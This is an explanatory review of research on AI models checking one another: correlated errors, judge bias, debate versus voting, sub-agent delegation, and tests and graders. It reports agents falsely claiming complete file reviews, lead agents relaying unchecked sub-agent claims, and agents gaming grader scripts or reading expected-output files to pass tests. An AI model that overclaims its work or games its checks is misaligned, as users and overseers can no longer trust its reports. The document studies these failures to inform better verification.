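A strong verifier helped weaker solvers more. On 181 fairly easy maths problems, Gemma2-9B was 10.3 points less accurate than Gemma2-27B. When GPT-4o filtered the solutions of both, the difference fell to 2.5 points. GPT-4o helped mainly because it was more capable than the solver. Two leading models of similar strength have a harder time checking each other, since each has to find the kind of mistake that few verifiers in this study could find.

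### How often two models make the same mistake

A verifier that solves the problem itself will pass a wrong answer if it makes the same mistake. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) measures this risk for pairs of models by counting how often both give the same wrong answer, among questions that at least one of them gets wrong. Suppose there are 100 such questions, both models are wrong on 40, and they give the same wrong answer on 24 of those 40. The joint failure rate is 40% and the agreement rate among joint failures is 60%. Their product, 24%, is the share of these questions on which comparing the two answers would not reveal an error.

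Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, measured how often two models chose the same wrong answer when both were wrong, using two public leaderboards of multiple-choice questions. On one, with 71 models, they agreed 60% of the time. Each question had three wrong options, so random mistakes would have matched a third of the time. On the other, with 349 models, they agreed 42% of the time, compared with about 13% by chance.

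Models from the same company agreed on wrong answers more often, and so did more accurate models. Accuracy had the larger effect on the smaller leaderboard, where sharing a company added about two percentage points to the agreement rate and both models being one standard deviation more accurate than average added more than 13. On the larger leaderboard, a shared company and a shared architecture each added about seven points, and higher accuracy added about five. Some of the effect of accuracy may come from faulty answer keys, because two models that both give the right answer will appear to share a mistake if the key is wrong.

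Different brand names don't guarantee different models either. A Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer on 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public connection between the two models.

Two studies compared how strongly models' errors correlate within and across model families. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) tested 15 models from nine families, including versions of Claude, GPT and Gemini. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (Gorbett, Shaham and Jana, 2026) tested 15 open models on true and false claims. It used probes, which are simple classifiers that read a model's internal activity instead of its written verdict.

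| Study and test | Correlation within a family | Correlation across families |
|---|---|---|
| Chen, mixed questions | 0.53 | 0.46 |
| Chen, harder questions (MMLU-Pro) | 0.40 | 0.38 |
| Gorbett and colleagues, first type of probe | 0.36 | 0.26 |
| Gorbett and colleagues, second type of probe | 0.42 | 0.35 |

Changing families reduced the correlation in every row, but by at most about 28%. Gorbett and colleagues then measured the errors that matter for cross-checking, which are the false claims that both models accept. With the first type of probe, the share of such claims fell from 9.8% within families to 8.9% across them, but with the second it rose from 8.4% to 8.9%.

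The formula for joint misses from an earlier section explains why. If two checkers each miss 20% of false claims and their errors have a correlation of 0.36, they both miss 9.8%. Reducing the correlation to 0.26 lowers this to 8.2%. Keeping the correlation at 0.36 but replacing one checker with a model that misses 15% lowers it about as much, to 8.1%. Joint misses for individual pairs in the study ranged from 0.5% to 29%, so users would do better choosing a checker by its measured miss rate than by its maker.

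This seems to conflict with Lu and colleagues' advice to use a model from a different family. But neither model in Gorbett and colleagues' experiment had written the claims, so the experiment would not have revealed any tendency for models to be convinced by reasoning similar to their own. Using a different family probably matters more when a model reviews another model's long argument than when it judges a short factual statement.

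Models from the same two companies can also make similar errors on one kind of task and largely unrelated errors on another. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.74 between the errors of Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions. *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.12 on 62 tasks. Forecasting questions exaggerate the correlation, because two models that both give an event a 70% chance record the same error if it doesn't happen, even if 70% was a sensible estimate. But human forecasters face the same difficulty, and the correlation between them is typically only 0.1 to 0.3.

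### Finding shared errors without an answer key

If two models agree on a false claim, asking them about the opposite claim can sometimes expose the error. Gorbett and colleagues give the example of the claims that 61 is smaller than 72 and that 61 is larger than 72. A model that accepts both must be wrong about one of them, and we can tell this without knowing which number is larger. If two models each accept both claims, they must both be wrong about the same one.

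This method gives only a minimum number of shared errors. Suppose both models accept the false claim in ten out of 100 such pairs. In six of those ten, they also accept the true claim, and the contradiction proves the error. In the other four, at least one model rejects the true claim, so the shared error goes undetected. When the researchers applied the test to written verdicts, up to 37% of the claims that two models jointly accepted were false, and contradictions alone could prove at least 11%. A model that has learned to answer opposite questions consistently will produce fewer contradictions, even if it is wrong just as often.

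High confidence also offers little protection against shared errors. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) tested GPT-4.1 and Claude on 46 graduate-level science questions and found 12 shared wrong answers, which both models tended to give with high confidence. The sample was too small to establish that the two agreed more often than they would by chance.

### More models, few extra votes

Adding more models helps less than adding the same number of independent judges would. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) tested nine models from seven families, mostly on judging whether one sentence follows from another. Together, their verdicts carried about as much information as 2.0 to 2.5 independent votes, and adding judges beyond the fifth brought almost no benefit.

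Yet when the best model is wrong, another model often has the right answer. On Chen's MMLU-Pro questions, the best model was right 85% of the time, and at least one of the 15 models was right 97% of the time. In principle, the others could have corrected four fifths of the best model's errors. On the legal questions in *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, at least one of 15 models was right 98.4% of the time, but a majority vote scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%.

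Part of this potential is illusory, because with 15 models and only a few options per question, at least one model will often guess correctly. When Chen removed the options from a set of graduate science questions, all the models failed on 12.7% of them. On competition maths, all 67 models in a larger pool failed on 5.2% of problems, about two and a half times as many as the correlations between pairs of models would predict. There seem to be problems that every model gets wrong, and choosing among the models' answers can't help with those.

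For the rest, the user needs a way to tell which model is right. Chen trained several programs to predict this from the question, and also asked GPT-5-mini to choose. GPT-5-mini picked the best overall model every time, so it did no better than using that model alone. The trained programs achieved at most a small part of the possible gain.

### Preference for one's own answers

Panickssery, Bowman and Feng reported in 2024 that models recognise their own text and rate it more highly. This could be bias, or the text could be better. Suppose models A and B disagree on 30 questions, with A right on 20 and B right on the other 10. If A then judges the answers and picks its own 20 times, it may be judging perfectly, but if it picks its own 27 times, at least seven of those choices must be wrong.

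*Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?*, a 2025 paper by Wei-Lin Chen and colleagues, examines whether models can be right to prefer their own answers. According to Zhou and colleagues, it found that models that are better at a task also judge answers to it more accurately. Telling good judgement from bias therefore requires questions with known answers.

Kim and colleagues used such questions to test models as judges, treating each judge's own answers as the answer key. Every judge overestimated the accuracy of models weaker than itself, often by more if they came from the same company. It also underestimated stronger models, because it marked their correct answers wrong when its own were incorrect. This happens without any favouritism, because a judge will approve an answer that makes the same mistake it does, whether the answer is its own or another model's. Hiding the name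 of the model that wrote an answer would therefore not remove the error.

### Debate between models

If one model has the right answer and the others don't, a discussion might help the others reach it. In 2023, Du and colleagues proposed a debate in which several copies of a model answer a question, read one another's answers and revise their own over several rounds. They reported that this gave better results than a single copy on maths and factual questions.

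Debate also involves several attempts and usually ends in a vote, so its benefit might come from the voting. Choi, Zhu and Li (2025), in *Debate or Vote*, separated the two by counting the votes of five agents before any discussion and again afterwards. These are the average scores on seven tests:

| Method | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| One agent | 72.1% | 62.0% |
| Vote without debate | 76.9% | 72.4% |
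| Two rounds of debate, then a vote | 73.8% | 69.3% |
| Five rounds of debate, then a vote | 70.5% | 67.6% |

Two rounds of debate require three answers from each agent instead of one, so voting scored higher with about a third as many answers. For Qwen, though, voting's lead came entirely from the two sets of arithmetic and school maths problems. On the other five tests, two rounds of debate averaged 70.3% and voting 69.1%. For Llama, voting also led on those five tests, by 66.1% to 64.7%.

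On arithmetic, debate made the Qwen agents' votes much less accurate. A vote on their first answers was right 99% of the time. After two rounds of debate the vote was right 76% of the time, and after three rounds 67%, both below the 81% that one agent scored alone. Agents that had been in a correct majority must have given up right answers after reading wrong ones.

Choi and colleagues also argue mathematically that debate shouldn't be expected to help. In their model, an agent has a weight for each possible answer and picks an answer with probability proportional to its weight. After each round, it adds one to an answer's weight for every agent that gave that answer. Suppose five agents each start with a weight of 6 on the right answer and 4 on a wrong one, so each has a 60% chance of being right. On average, three agents give the right answer and two the wrong one, so the weights become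 9 and 6, and the chance is still 60%.

A single round of debate can raise or lower an agent's chance of being right. If four of the five agents start out right, the chance rises from 60% to 67% (10/15), and if only one does, it falls to 47% (7/15). Averaged over all outcomes, it stays at 60%, which makes the process a martingale. A vote on the five first answers is right 68% of the time. Debate can make the final vote less accurate, because agents that have read the same answers are no longer independent.

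This argument assumes that agents count answers without considering the reasons for them. Supporters of debate can reply that sound arguments should persuade more agents than faulty ones, which would raise the chance of a right answer with each round. But if faulty arguments were more persuasive, the model would overestimate how well debate works. The Qwen agents scored below a single agent on arithmetic, which suggests that this can happen.

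Debate should therefore help when agents can tell which of two arguments is right. In the experiment by Zhao and colleagues described in the previous section, Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking usually picked the right solution from difficult pairs, while GPT-4o did worse than guessing. A debate between agents like Gemini is therefore much more likely to spread the right answer. Choi and colleagues improved on ordinary debate by changing the procedure so that right answers had more influence than wrong ones or were more likely to survive each round.

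### Nine adjudicators and a rejected paper

In a December 2026 study, Yuxiang Wei and colleagues tested what happens when models read one another's opinions on whether a scientific paper deserves publication, a question without a clear answer. They had eight models from different families review 1,404 papers submitted to six machine-learning conferences, according to Newsroom America's *When eight AI reviewers agree on the wrong answer* (2026). Together, the models did not mention 33–47% of the weaknesses that human reviewers had identified. The panel agreed with independent human ratings about as well as 2.4 to 3 human reviewers would.

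The researchers then asked nine AI adjudicators to recommend accepting or rejecting papers based on the reviews. After reading the AI reviews of one paper that the conference had rejected, all nine recommended accepting it. When they read the original human reviews, a majority recommended rejecting it. Over the whole experiment, all nine disagreed with the conference on 11.2% of papers after reading AI reviews, and on 5.8% after reading human ones.

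This comparison favours the human reviews, because the conferences based their decisions on them. An adjudicator who reads the same reviews as the conference will tend to reach the same decision, even if the AI reviews are just as good. The conference may also have been wrong. King and Worthington (2026), in *AI Article Reviews Dominate Human Peer Reviews at Their Best*, rated AI reviews above those of well-paid human experts on every measure they could construct.

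In the same study, when the eight reviewers read one another's reviews, their ratings moved closer together but no closer to the human ratings. Showing a second model the first model's verdict before asking for its opinion is therefore likely to increase agreement, but not necessarily to improve the answer. Newsroom America suggests that newsrooms have each model check a story separately against the original evidence, and compare the results only afterwards.

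## Does delegating work to sub-agents reduce errors?

With delegation, each sub-agent works on a separate part of the question, whereas in a vote or a debate every model works on the whole question. The lead agent sees only what the sub-agents report. Search results and dead ends stay in the sub-agents' context windows, which leaves the lead agent more room to plan and check, but it has to judge the reports without seeing the work behind them.

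### One question, from brief to answer

*SearchSwarm* (Lan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes how a research system of this kind handles one question. The question gives seven clues and asks for the name of a motorway in eastern Australia. The clues include that the first northern section had opened by late 2025, that the project once had a different name, and that the consortium building it had already built the first part of a national railway project begun in late 2018. The answer is the Coomera Connector in Queensland.

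The lead agent first divided the clues among three sub-agents, all fresh instances of the same model. One looked for the motorway, one for the railway project and one for the former name. A bad division of the work can make the right answer impossible to find. *From Delegation to Coordination* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar system that had to identify a cricket match from the 1980s. The lead agent picked five candidate matches and gave one to each of five sub-agents. If the right match had not been among them, the sub-agents could have checked every candidate perfectly and still not found it.

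Each sub-agent starts with only its brief, so it lacks any context the lead agent leaves out and may treat a guess in the brief as a fact. In the motorway case, the lead agent first guessed that the railway project started between Geelong and Ballarat, in Victoria, but it started at Parkes, in New South Wales. If the lead agent had presented its guess as a fact in a brief, a sub-agent could have searched the wrong state. Lan and colleagues therefore instruct the lead agent to separate facts from hypotheses, explain why the task matters and list what it has already ruled out.

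When briefs are too short, sub-agents can interpret the task differently or duplicate each other's work. In June 2025, Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* described an early version whose lead agent gave instructions such as "research the semiconductor shortage". One sub-agent studied the 2021 shortage of car chips, while two others did the same research on supply chains in 2025.

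A fuller brief can also make a sub-agent less independent. Later in the motorway search, the lead agent suspected that Fulton Hogan had led both construction consortia. In its brief, it asked a sub-agent to check this and suggested search terms containing the company's name. This saved effort, but a sub-agent that knows which answer the lead agent expects may accept that answer on weak evidence.

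While a sub-agent works, the lead agent can't see which pages it opens or ignores, or how it chooses between conflicting ones. Anthropic's human testers noticed that early agents favored web pages written to rank high in search engines over better sources, such as academic papers. A lead agent that reads only the sub-agent's conclusions would have trouble noticing this.

The sub-agent then condenses its work into a report, which can leave out doubts and contrary evidence. SearchSwarm requires the sub-agent to cite a source that directly supports each important conclusion, and to mark any source it saw only as an extract in search results. The lead agent can open a cited page and compare it with the claim, but it cannot tell from the citations what the sub-agent left out or never found.

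All three sub-agents named the Coomera Connector. The lead agent rechecked the clues and noticed that different consortia had built the railway and the motorway, and that only Fulton Hogan belonged to both. It sent out two more sub-agents to check this and the clue about funding. One reported that Fulton Hogan had led both consortia, which made the clue fit. The lead agent had found a real weakness in the three matching reports, but it relied on another sub-agent's report to resolve it.

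In the cricket case, the lead agent opened the scorecard of the one match that still fitted, but not those of the four its sub-agents had ruled out. A check like this can catch a match that a sub-agent wrongly accepted, but not one it wrongly rejected. In the right match, three players were out without scoring. If the sub-agent had counted only two, the lead agent would probably have dropped the right answer without looking at the scorecard.

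According to *Only as Safe as the Weakest Agent* (Wang and Mannby, 2026), lead agents may also accept a false report from a sub-agent that they would resist if it came from a peer.

Finally, the lead agent can introduce new mistakes too when it combines the reports into an answer. In the motorway case, it wrote that the name "Coomera Connector" became public in August 2025, but in the same explanation it cited government documents from 2020 and 2021 that already use the name. For the August 2025 date, it cited a news article that it had seen only as an extract in search results. The mistake didn't affect the answer, but a reader who saw the citation would have had no reason to doubt the date.

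Combining results seems to be the hardest part of the lead agent's job. In *SwarmBench*, Gao, Jin and colleagues (2026) had a language model grade how well ten lead models divided tasks, delegated them and combined the results. Combining scored lowest overall, and the drop was largest for long surveys of research papers and for tables built from web searches. The lead models in this test could not use tools, so they could not reopen a source when two reports disagreed.

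Failures in checking are common enough to have their own group in MAST, a 2025 classification of multi-agent failures by Cemri and colleagues. It lists 14 kinds of failure in three groups: poor instructions or system design, misunderstandings between agents, and failures in checking, where a system stops too early, skips a check or checks badly.

### Do citations and checks on reports help?

Lan and colleagues tested their instructions with DeepSeek V3.2 on 200 questions from BrowseComp, the web-search test that OpenAI also used for its ultra setting.

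| Set-up | Score |
|---|---|
| No sub-agents | 47.7% |
| Sub-agents available, with only a basic description of the tool | 50.0% |
| Sub-agents with the full instructions | 57.7% |

The instructions mattered more than the ability to delegate. They encouraged delegation, asked for full briefs, left the main decisions to the lead agent and required citations. Lan and colleagues did not test removing only the citation requirement, so its share of the gain is unknown. The model also delegated much more often with the full instructions, which could explain part of the improvement.

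The researchers then trained a smaller model on successful runs of the system, which raised its score on all of BrowseComp from 43.4% to 68.1%. Before this training, the model never used a sub-agent, even with the full instructions. The training also raised its score without sub-agents from 43.5% to 52.0% on the 200 questions, so about a third of the improvement did not depend on delegating.

Wu and colleagues add two formal checks. In the local check, another instance of the same model compares each report with its brief and evidence. If the report fails, the sub-agent must revise it or do more research. In the global check, an instance of the model examines the final answer's main claims and citations and checks whether the answer meets every condition in the question. If the answer fails, the lead agent continues the research.

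Wu and colleagues report no test with either check removed, so their results do not show how much the checks help. During the research, a separate model that knew the right answers graded the sub-agents' reports as helpful, neutral or harmful, where harmful meant making a confident and seriously misleading claim. In the best version of the system, 31.5% of reports were helpful and 9.9% were harmful. The harmful reports had got past the local check and could have misled the research. The verifier was the same model as the sub-agent, so it may have missed many of the same errors.

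Wu and colleagues used these grades to train the system. Their method never rewards a harmful report or penalises a helpful one. The more obvious method, rewarding every agent based on whether the final answer is right, can reward a sub-agent whose misleading report the lead agent ignored and penalise one whose good report the lead agent failed to use. The table shows the results on BrowseComp. All three methods started from a model already trained on example runs.

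| Training | Accuracy | Helpful reports | Harmful reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Example runs only | 72.5% | 27.1% | 12.9% |
| Then reward the lead agent only | 70.4% | 27.4% | 11.2% |
| Then reward all agents alike | 71.0% | 21.2% | 13.8% |
| Then adjust rewards by report grades | 73.5% | 31.5% | 9.9% |

Rewarding all agents alike produced fewer helpful reports and more harmful ones than at the starting point. The new method reversed this, but accuracy was only one point, or about a dozen questions, higher than at the start. Speed was the clearer benefit, as the agents' longest chain of sequential steps became 39% shorter.

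The researchers also ran five models with and without sub-agents.

| Model | Without sub-agents | With sub-agents |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-Max | 63.2% | 72.3% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 67.4% | 75.3% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 65.2% | 71.2% |
| Ling-3-Flash, before training | 59.0% | 58.0% |
| Ling-3-Flash, after training | 66.5% | 73.5% |

Four of the five models gained between six and nine points. Ling-3-Flash gained nothing until it was trained to delegate, although the same checks were in place before and after training. The two set-ups had the same budget, but Wu and colleagues report token use only for the runs with sub-agents, so the single agents may have left more of their budget unused.

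### More agents or more tokens?

One of the best-known figures in favour of delegation comes from Anthropic's account of its research system, where a team of agents scored 90.2% higher than a single agent on the company's internal research test. This is a relative gain, so a score of 40 would become about 76. Claude Opus 4 led a team of Claude Sonnet 4 sub-agents, and the single agent was also Opus 4. One task was to list all the board members of the information technology companies in the S&P 500. The team found the answer by dividing the work among sub-agents, while the single agent searched slowly, one step at a time, and failed.

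This comparison did not control for compute. Anthropic says its single agents typically use about four times as many tokens as an ordinary chat, and its multi-agent systems about 15 times as many, so a team uses nearly four times as many tokens as one agent. Anthropic also says that multi-agent systems "work mainly because they help spend enough tokens to solve the ...".

It supports this with an analysis of BrowseComp, where token use alone explained 80% of the variation in performance. Adding the number of tool calls and the choice of model brought this to 95%. These figures come from a different test than the 90.2% gain, so they don't mean that tokens caused 80% of that gain. But they suggest that a single agent with a larger budget might have closed much of the gap, if the work fit in its context window.

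However, more delegation does not always go with better results. In SearchSwarm, the lead agent usually called sub-agents two to five times on questions it got right, and often many more times on questions it got wrong. Hard questions lead to more searching, which often still doesn't produce a correct answer.

Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, compared teams of agents with single agents at matched budgets. They ran 260 combinations of model, task and team design, keeping the tools and instructions the same. The models came from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. In the simplest team design, the agents work separately and the system combines their results. In others, a coordinator directs the agents, the agents exchange messages directly, or both.

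| Task | Team design | Change from a single agent |
|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | Coordinator | +80.8% |
| Web browsing | Direct messages | +9.2% |
| Planning in a game | All four designs | −39% to −70% |

These changes are also relative. A financial question often splits into parts that do not depend on one another, such as a company's revenues, costs and debts, and a coordinator can combine the results. In the planning game, each step depends on the ones before it, so an agent that knows only part of the plan can easily choose a step that makes a later one impossible. With a fixed token budget, agents that explain things to one another also have fewer tokens left for the plan.

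Teams also did worse on tasks that needed many different tools, and on tasks where a single agent already scored above about 45%. A higher single-agent score leaves fewer errors to fix and more correct answers to spoil, as when revising a strong model's answers.

The 45% figure is not a general limit, though. In Wu and colleagues' experiment, single agents scored well above 60% and still gained from delegating. The statistical model behind the figure explains only about 37% of the variation in results. It is better at identifying the best team design, which it did for 87% of the configurations held back for testing. This suggests that the structure of a task is a better guide than the single agent's score to whether delegation will help.

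Kim and colleagues also measured how errors spread through the steps of the work. By their measure, errors grew 17.2-fold when agents worked separately and 4.4-fold with a coordinator. This does not mean that final answers were wrong 17 times as often, which would be impossible if a single agent failed even 10% of the time. A majority vote can cancel out one agent's mistake, but on a long task each agent keeps building on its own mistakes, and without a coordinator the system combines the results unchecked. A coordinator catches some of these errors, but far from all.

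### One instruction, opposite results

Two leading models can respond very differently to the same instruction to delegate. *Singularity-Bench* (Zhou, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) tests AI agents on building systems for developing AI. One task gives them 12 hours and four graphics processors (GPUs) to write software that runs a large language model for many coding sessions at once. The score is the income the software would earn per GPU-hour at fixed prices. SGLang, a widely used human-written program for this purpose, scores $8.18.

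When Zhou and colleagues merely allowed sub-agents, neither model used any. They then required at least five sub-agent tasks.

| Model | Income alone | Income with sub-agents | Cost alone | Cost with sub-agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5, high effort | $7.31 | $10.32 | $56 | $102 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol, max effort | $9.70 | $2.09 | $43 | $70 |

The two models divided the work differently. Opus 5.5 started six sub-agents. It gave each one that was writing or timing low-level code its own GPU, with a memory limit, and forbade most of them to start the server or stop other programs. The sub-agents could test their ideas on real hardware without interfering with one another.

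GPT-6.1 Sol started 18 sub-agents but kept nearly all the GPU work for itself. It gave each sub-agent a small piece of code or a single setting to improve, which led to many small changes to the slow server the task supplied. When working alone, it had replaced that server with its own design within the first hour, spreading each step of the calculation over all four GPUs. With sub-agents, it considered a similar change, but one sub-agent warned that it would require "a new execution/cache/loader stack, not a safe flag change", so GPT-6.1 Sol kept the supplied server's design.

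The warning accurately described the work involved, but following it was a mistake. The sub-agent had examined one proposal and could not weigh it against the rest of the project. The lead agent could have done so, but it based the most important decision on a narrow report. Lan and colleagues try to avoid this risk by keeping such decisions with the lead agent.

Coordination also took time away from testing. GPT-6.1 Sol used about 28% of its own tool calls to manage sub-agents, and it completed eight full-length tests, compared with 21 when it worked alone. Much of what the sub-agents wrote never reached the server. The finished software took 34 seconds to answer a typical request, up from about eight.

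These explanations come from the models' notes and logs, but each figure in the table comes from a single run, and results varied widely even without sub-agents. Opus 5.5 earned $11.07 alone at medium effort, more than it earned at high effort with sub-agents. GPT-6.1 Sol earned between $1.55 and $6.29 alone at lower effort levels, so it could build a poor server without sub-agents too. Opus 5.5's solo run at high effort stopped after 7.2 of its 12 hours. If the requirement to delegate kept the model working longer, that could explain some of its gain.

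### Complete reviews that were not complete

Delegation seems well suited to reviewing a large collection of files, since several agents can read different parts at the same time. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos et al., 2026) tested whether agents that review files read them all, and whether they report it when they don't. The researchers gave 12 models five collections of 100 to 519 files, including code, mathematical proofs and a software team's task list. Each collection contained one to four planted defects. The researchers counted a file as covered if the agent or one of its sub-agents saw even one line that appeared in no other file.

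Even by this lenient standard, 68% of reviews missed at least one file. In 80% of these incomplete reviews, the agent claimed to have read everything or did not mention the gap. In one run, Claude Sonnet 5 opened one of 240 proofs and told the user it had read all of them in full.

When Claude Sonnet 5 and Claude Fable 5 left a review incomplete, they falsely claimed to have completed it in 24 of 43 runs with sub-agents (56%) and 63 of 85 without (74%). This difference may come from the files rather than from delegation, because the agents chose when to delegate and did so more often on some collections than on others.

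Smyth and colleagues therefore ran a controlled experiment with six Claude and GPT models, requiring sub-agents in 600 runs and forbidding them in another 600. For Sonnet 5 and Fable 5, the apparent advantage disappeared. When their reviews were incomplete, these two models falsely claimed to have finished 66% of the time with sub-agents (52 of 79) and 63% without (82 of 131), with counts calculated from the study's percentages.

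The next table shows the results for all six models. The last three rows, also calculated from the study's percentages, break down the incomplete reviews.

| | Sub-agents forbidden | Sub-agents required |
|---|---|---|
| Average share of files covered | 86.9% | 97.3% |
| Planted defects reported | 49.9% | 69.6% |
| Incomplete reviews, out of 600 | 342 | 195 |
| Falsely claimed to be complete | 207 | 98 |
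| Did not mention the gap | 69 | 85 |
| Admitted the gap | 66 | 12 |

Requiring agents to use sub-agents improved their reviews. The agents covered more files, found more defects and made fewer than half as many false claims. But when a review was still incomplete, the agent was less likely to say so, and the share of incomplete reviews that misled the user rose from 81% to 94%.

Among reviews that mentioned no gap, the share that were complete rose from 258 of 534 (48%) without sub-agents to 405 of 588 (69%) with them, assuming that none of the complete reviews mentioned a gap. Delegation therefore made these reviews more trustworthy, though nearly a third were still incomplete. It did so even though it almost eliminated honest admissions of gaps.

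Admissions may have become so rare for at least two reasons. An agent that works alone has a record in its context of every file it opened, while a lead agent may not know that a sub-agent skipped a file. Lead agents may also pass on sub-agents' claims unchecked. In documentation quoted by Smyth and colleagues, Anthropic acknowledges that Claude Opus 5 "can relay claims from subagents to users without verifying them".

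With sub-agents, the gaps were also smaller and so easier to overlook. Based on the averages in the table, incomplete reviews missed about 23% of the files without sub-agents and about 8% with them. A lead agent that receives reports on 92% of the files may mistake them for reports on all of the files.

The experiment did not control for token use, so some of the improvement may come from reading more rather than from dividing the work. Every collection fitted into a single context window, so an agent working alone could have read all the files if it had kept going. But models often stop early, and giving each sub-agent a shorter list of files seems to be one way to avoid this.

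In one review of 100 files describing a company's computer systems, Claude Fable 5 read most of the files itself and gave the rest to a sub-agent. The sub-agent found the planted defect, a disabled fraud alarm. Fable 5 confirmed this in the file before reporting it, and told the user which parts it had read and which it had delegated. Checking the sub-agent's finding protects the user from a false report, but it would not have helped if the sub-agent had overlooked the defect or never opened the file. To find skipped files, Smyth and colleagues compared the list of files with the agents' recorded tool output, which a simple program can do without asking the agents what they read.

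## What changes when the check uses tests, proofs or sources?

A program that compares a list of files with a record of which ones an agent opened gives the same result however confident the agent's report is. Checks like this still make errors, but not necessarily on the same answers as the model. A model that has written 312 for 14 times 23 may find 312 just as plausible on a second look, while a calculator gives 322. Two models often accept the same mistake, so a check whose errors are unrelated to the model's can catch many mistakes that a second model would miss.

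A model that enters the wrong numbers into a calculator, though, gets outside evidence for a wrong answer. Tests, proof checkers and sources have the same weakness because each checks something narrower than the user's question. Someone still has to make sure that it checks the right thing.

### What a failed test adds

A test runs a program on a chosen input and compares the output with an expected value. A pass shows only that the program gave the expected output on that input. A failure shows that something is wrong, and usually also gives the input, the expected value and what the program returned. *Looping Is Not Reliability* (2026) cites a finding by Tyen and colleagues that models often can't locate errors they could correct if someone pointed them out, so these details should be useful to them.

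*Falsification, Not Exposure* (2026) tested which part of the feedback helps small code models. Showing a model its failing code again made it do worse. Adding facts from the test run made up for the loss, and on the main sample these facts worked better than a placebo shown with the same code. Unlike the failing code, the test results give the model new information.

But feedback can make up for a loss without improving on a fresh attempt. In *Try Again, Don't Look Back* (2026), small models did better when they wrote a new program without seeing the old one or the test messages. The feedback harmed the smallest models and made little difference to those with 7 billion parameters. When the comparison included these blind retries, the advantage of real feedback over a placebo was indistinguishable from zero.

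A fresh start also did well in *Rethinking Self-Repair in Code-as-Policy Agents* (2026), a study of models that write programs to control robots. The feedback in the last two rows was a short text based on a rough label for the type of failure.

| What the model did after a failure | Failures recovered |
|---|---|
| Reflected on the failure and repaired the program | 25.0% |
| Edited the program, with short feedback | 21.4% |
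| Wrote a new program, with short feedback | 89.7% |

The study doesn't establish why editing did so badly, because the instructions differed as well as access to the old code. The diagnosis seems to have mattered little, since feedback written for a different type of failure worked about as well as feedback for the right one. The difference was 0.8 points, with a margin of error of about six. In an earlier comparison on 252 failures, reflection did 45 points worse than trying again with no feedback.

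The external check was still useful in the robot study. Every retry followed a failed run, so the outcome of the run determined which programs to replace, as the verifier does in resampling. These models benefited more from a reliable verdict than from an explanation. Stronger models may get more from explanations, as Qwen3-8B did from criticism of its maths solutions in Wu and Raghunathan's experiment.

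A test result also applies only to the version of the program that ran. If an agent changes a line after its tests pass and reports success without rerunning them, it is delivering a program it has not tested.

### A test with the same misunderstanding

Suppose a shop asks for free delivery on orders of £50 or more, and a £5 charge on smaller ones. An agent misreads this as "more than £50" and writes a function and a test:

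```python
def delivery(total):
    if total > 50:
        return 0
    return 5
assert delivery(50) == 5
```

The agent chose the most revealing input, an order of exactly £50, but the test passes because the agent took the expected value from its own misreading. Running the test correctly confirms that the function returns 5, but the shop wanted 0. If the agent writes more tests from the same misreading, they will pass too.

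The survey *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026) describes this as a general problem with tests that models write alongside wrong code. It cites CoSPlay, a method that improves a population of programs and a population of tests together, using each to find faults in the other. This can expose a disagreement between a program and a test, but not a misreading they share.

The expected values need to come from somewhere else. *Multi-step SWE* (2026), a set of long coding tasks, builds its tests from the same material as the instructions wherever possible. Some tasks use an official test suite, such as the one for the programming language Lua. Others compare the agent's program with an established one, such as the database program SQLite. In the delivery example, the shop's past invoices could supply the expected values, as long as they include an order of exactly £50.

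### Graders that pass too easily

Developers who train coding models need thousands of tasks with automatic graders, and they often have an agent write the graders. The K2 Team at the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence describes how this can go wrong in *K2-Horizon* (November 2026), its report on a family of six open models.

The team started from real changes to software projects. For each one, an agent set up a copy of the project from before the change and wrote a script to grade solutions. The system accepted the script only if it failed the original code and passed the code with the human programmer's fix. This "fail-to-pass" rule excludes scripts that approve everything, but an agent can satisfy it without testing the program, for example by checking whether the files from the fix are present. The agent often took such shortcuts in early runs, because a script that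 simply reports success is much easier to write than one that runs real tests.

The team first added automatic checks for known tricks, such as searching the code for the text of the fix or discarding the test result. Agents got around these with custom commands. The team then added a model that reads the grader's code and a record of its run. It checks that a recognised testing tool ran, that the verdict came from real comparisons, and that the results differed between the original and the fixed code. About 64,000 tasks passed validation. Another model-based review rated 38,000 of them as high quality, based on how an agent did on each task.

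This remedy relies on a model's judgement again, although the model can use a record of what the computer did. The K2 Team does not report how many bad graders the reviewing model misses. The fail-to-pass rule also tries each grader on only two programs. In the delivery example, suppose the old code charges everyone £5 and the only test is an £80 order. The grader fails the old code and passes the correct fix, as the rule requires, but it also passes the faulty function above.

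*Veritas* (2026) tests graders more strictly. It gives a grader the correct solution, two alternative correct solutions, several near misses (solutions with a small fault) and a run that does nothing. On 89 tasks, the graders judged all of these correctly. On another group of tasks, they caught an average of 53% of the near misses, and on some they could not tell a correct solution from a run that did nothing.

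Graders also reject good work. *Veritas* reports that the official solutions to 22 of 66 tasks in the command-line benchmark Terminal-Bench failed those tasks' own tests, though some of these failures may come from the researchers' set-up. *Multi-step SWE* reports that when OpenAI reviewed a sample of tasks from SWE-bench, the collection of real software bugs, in 2024, it flagged 61.1% for tests that might reject valid solutions. OpenAI used this review to produce a cleaner version of the benchmark.

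A program can also pass tests by reading the answers. On one *Multi-step SWE* task, a program could pass 62 of 133 cases by opening the file of expected outputs. The researchers fixed this by running the graded program without permission to read that file. An external check is independent only if the model cannot change it, read its answers or choose what it measures.

### Proofs that models check

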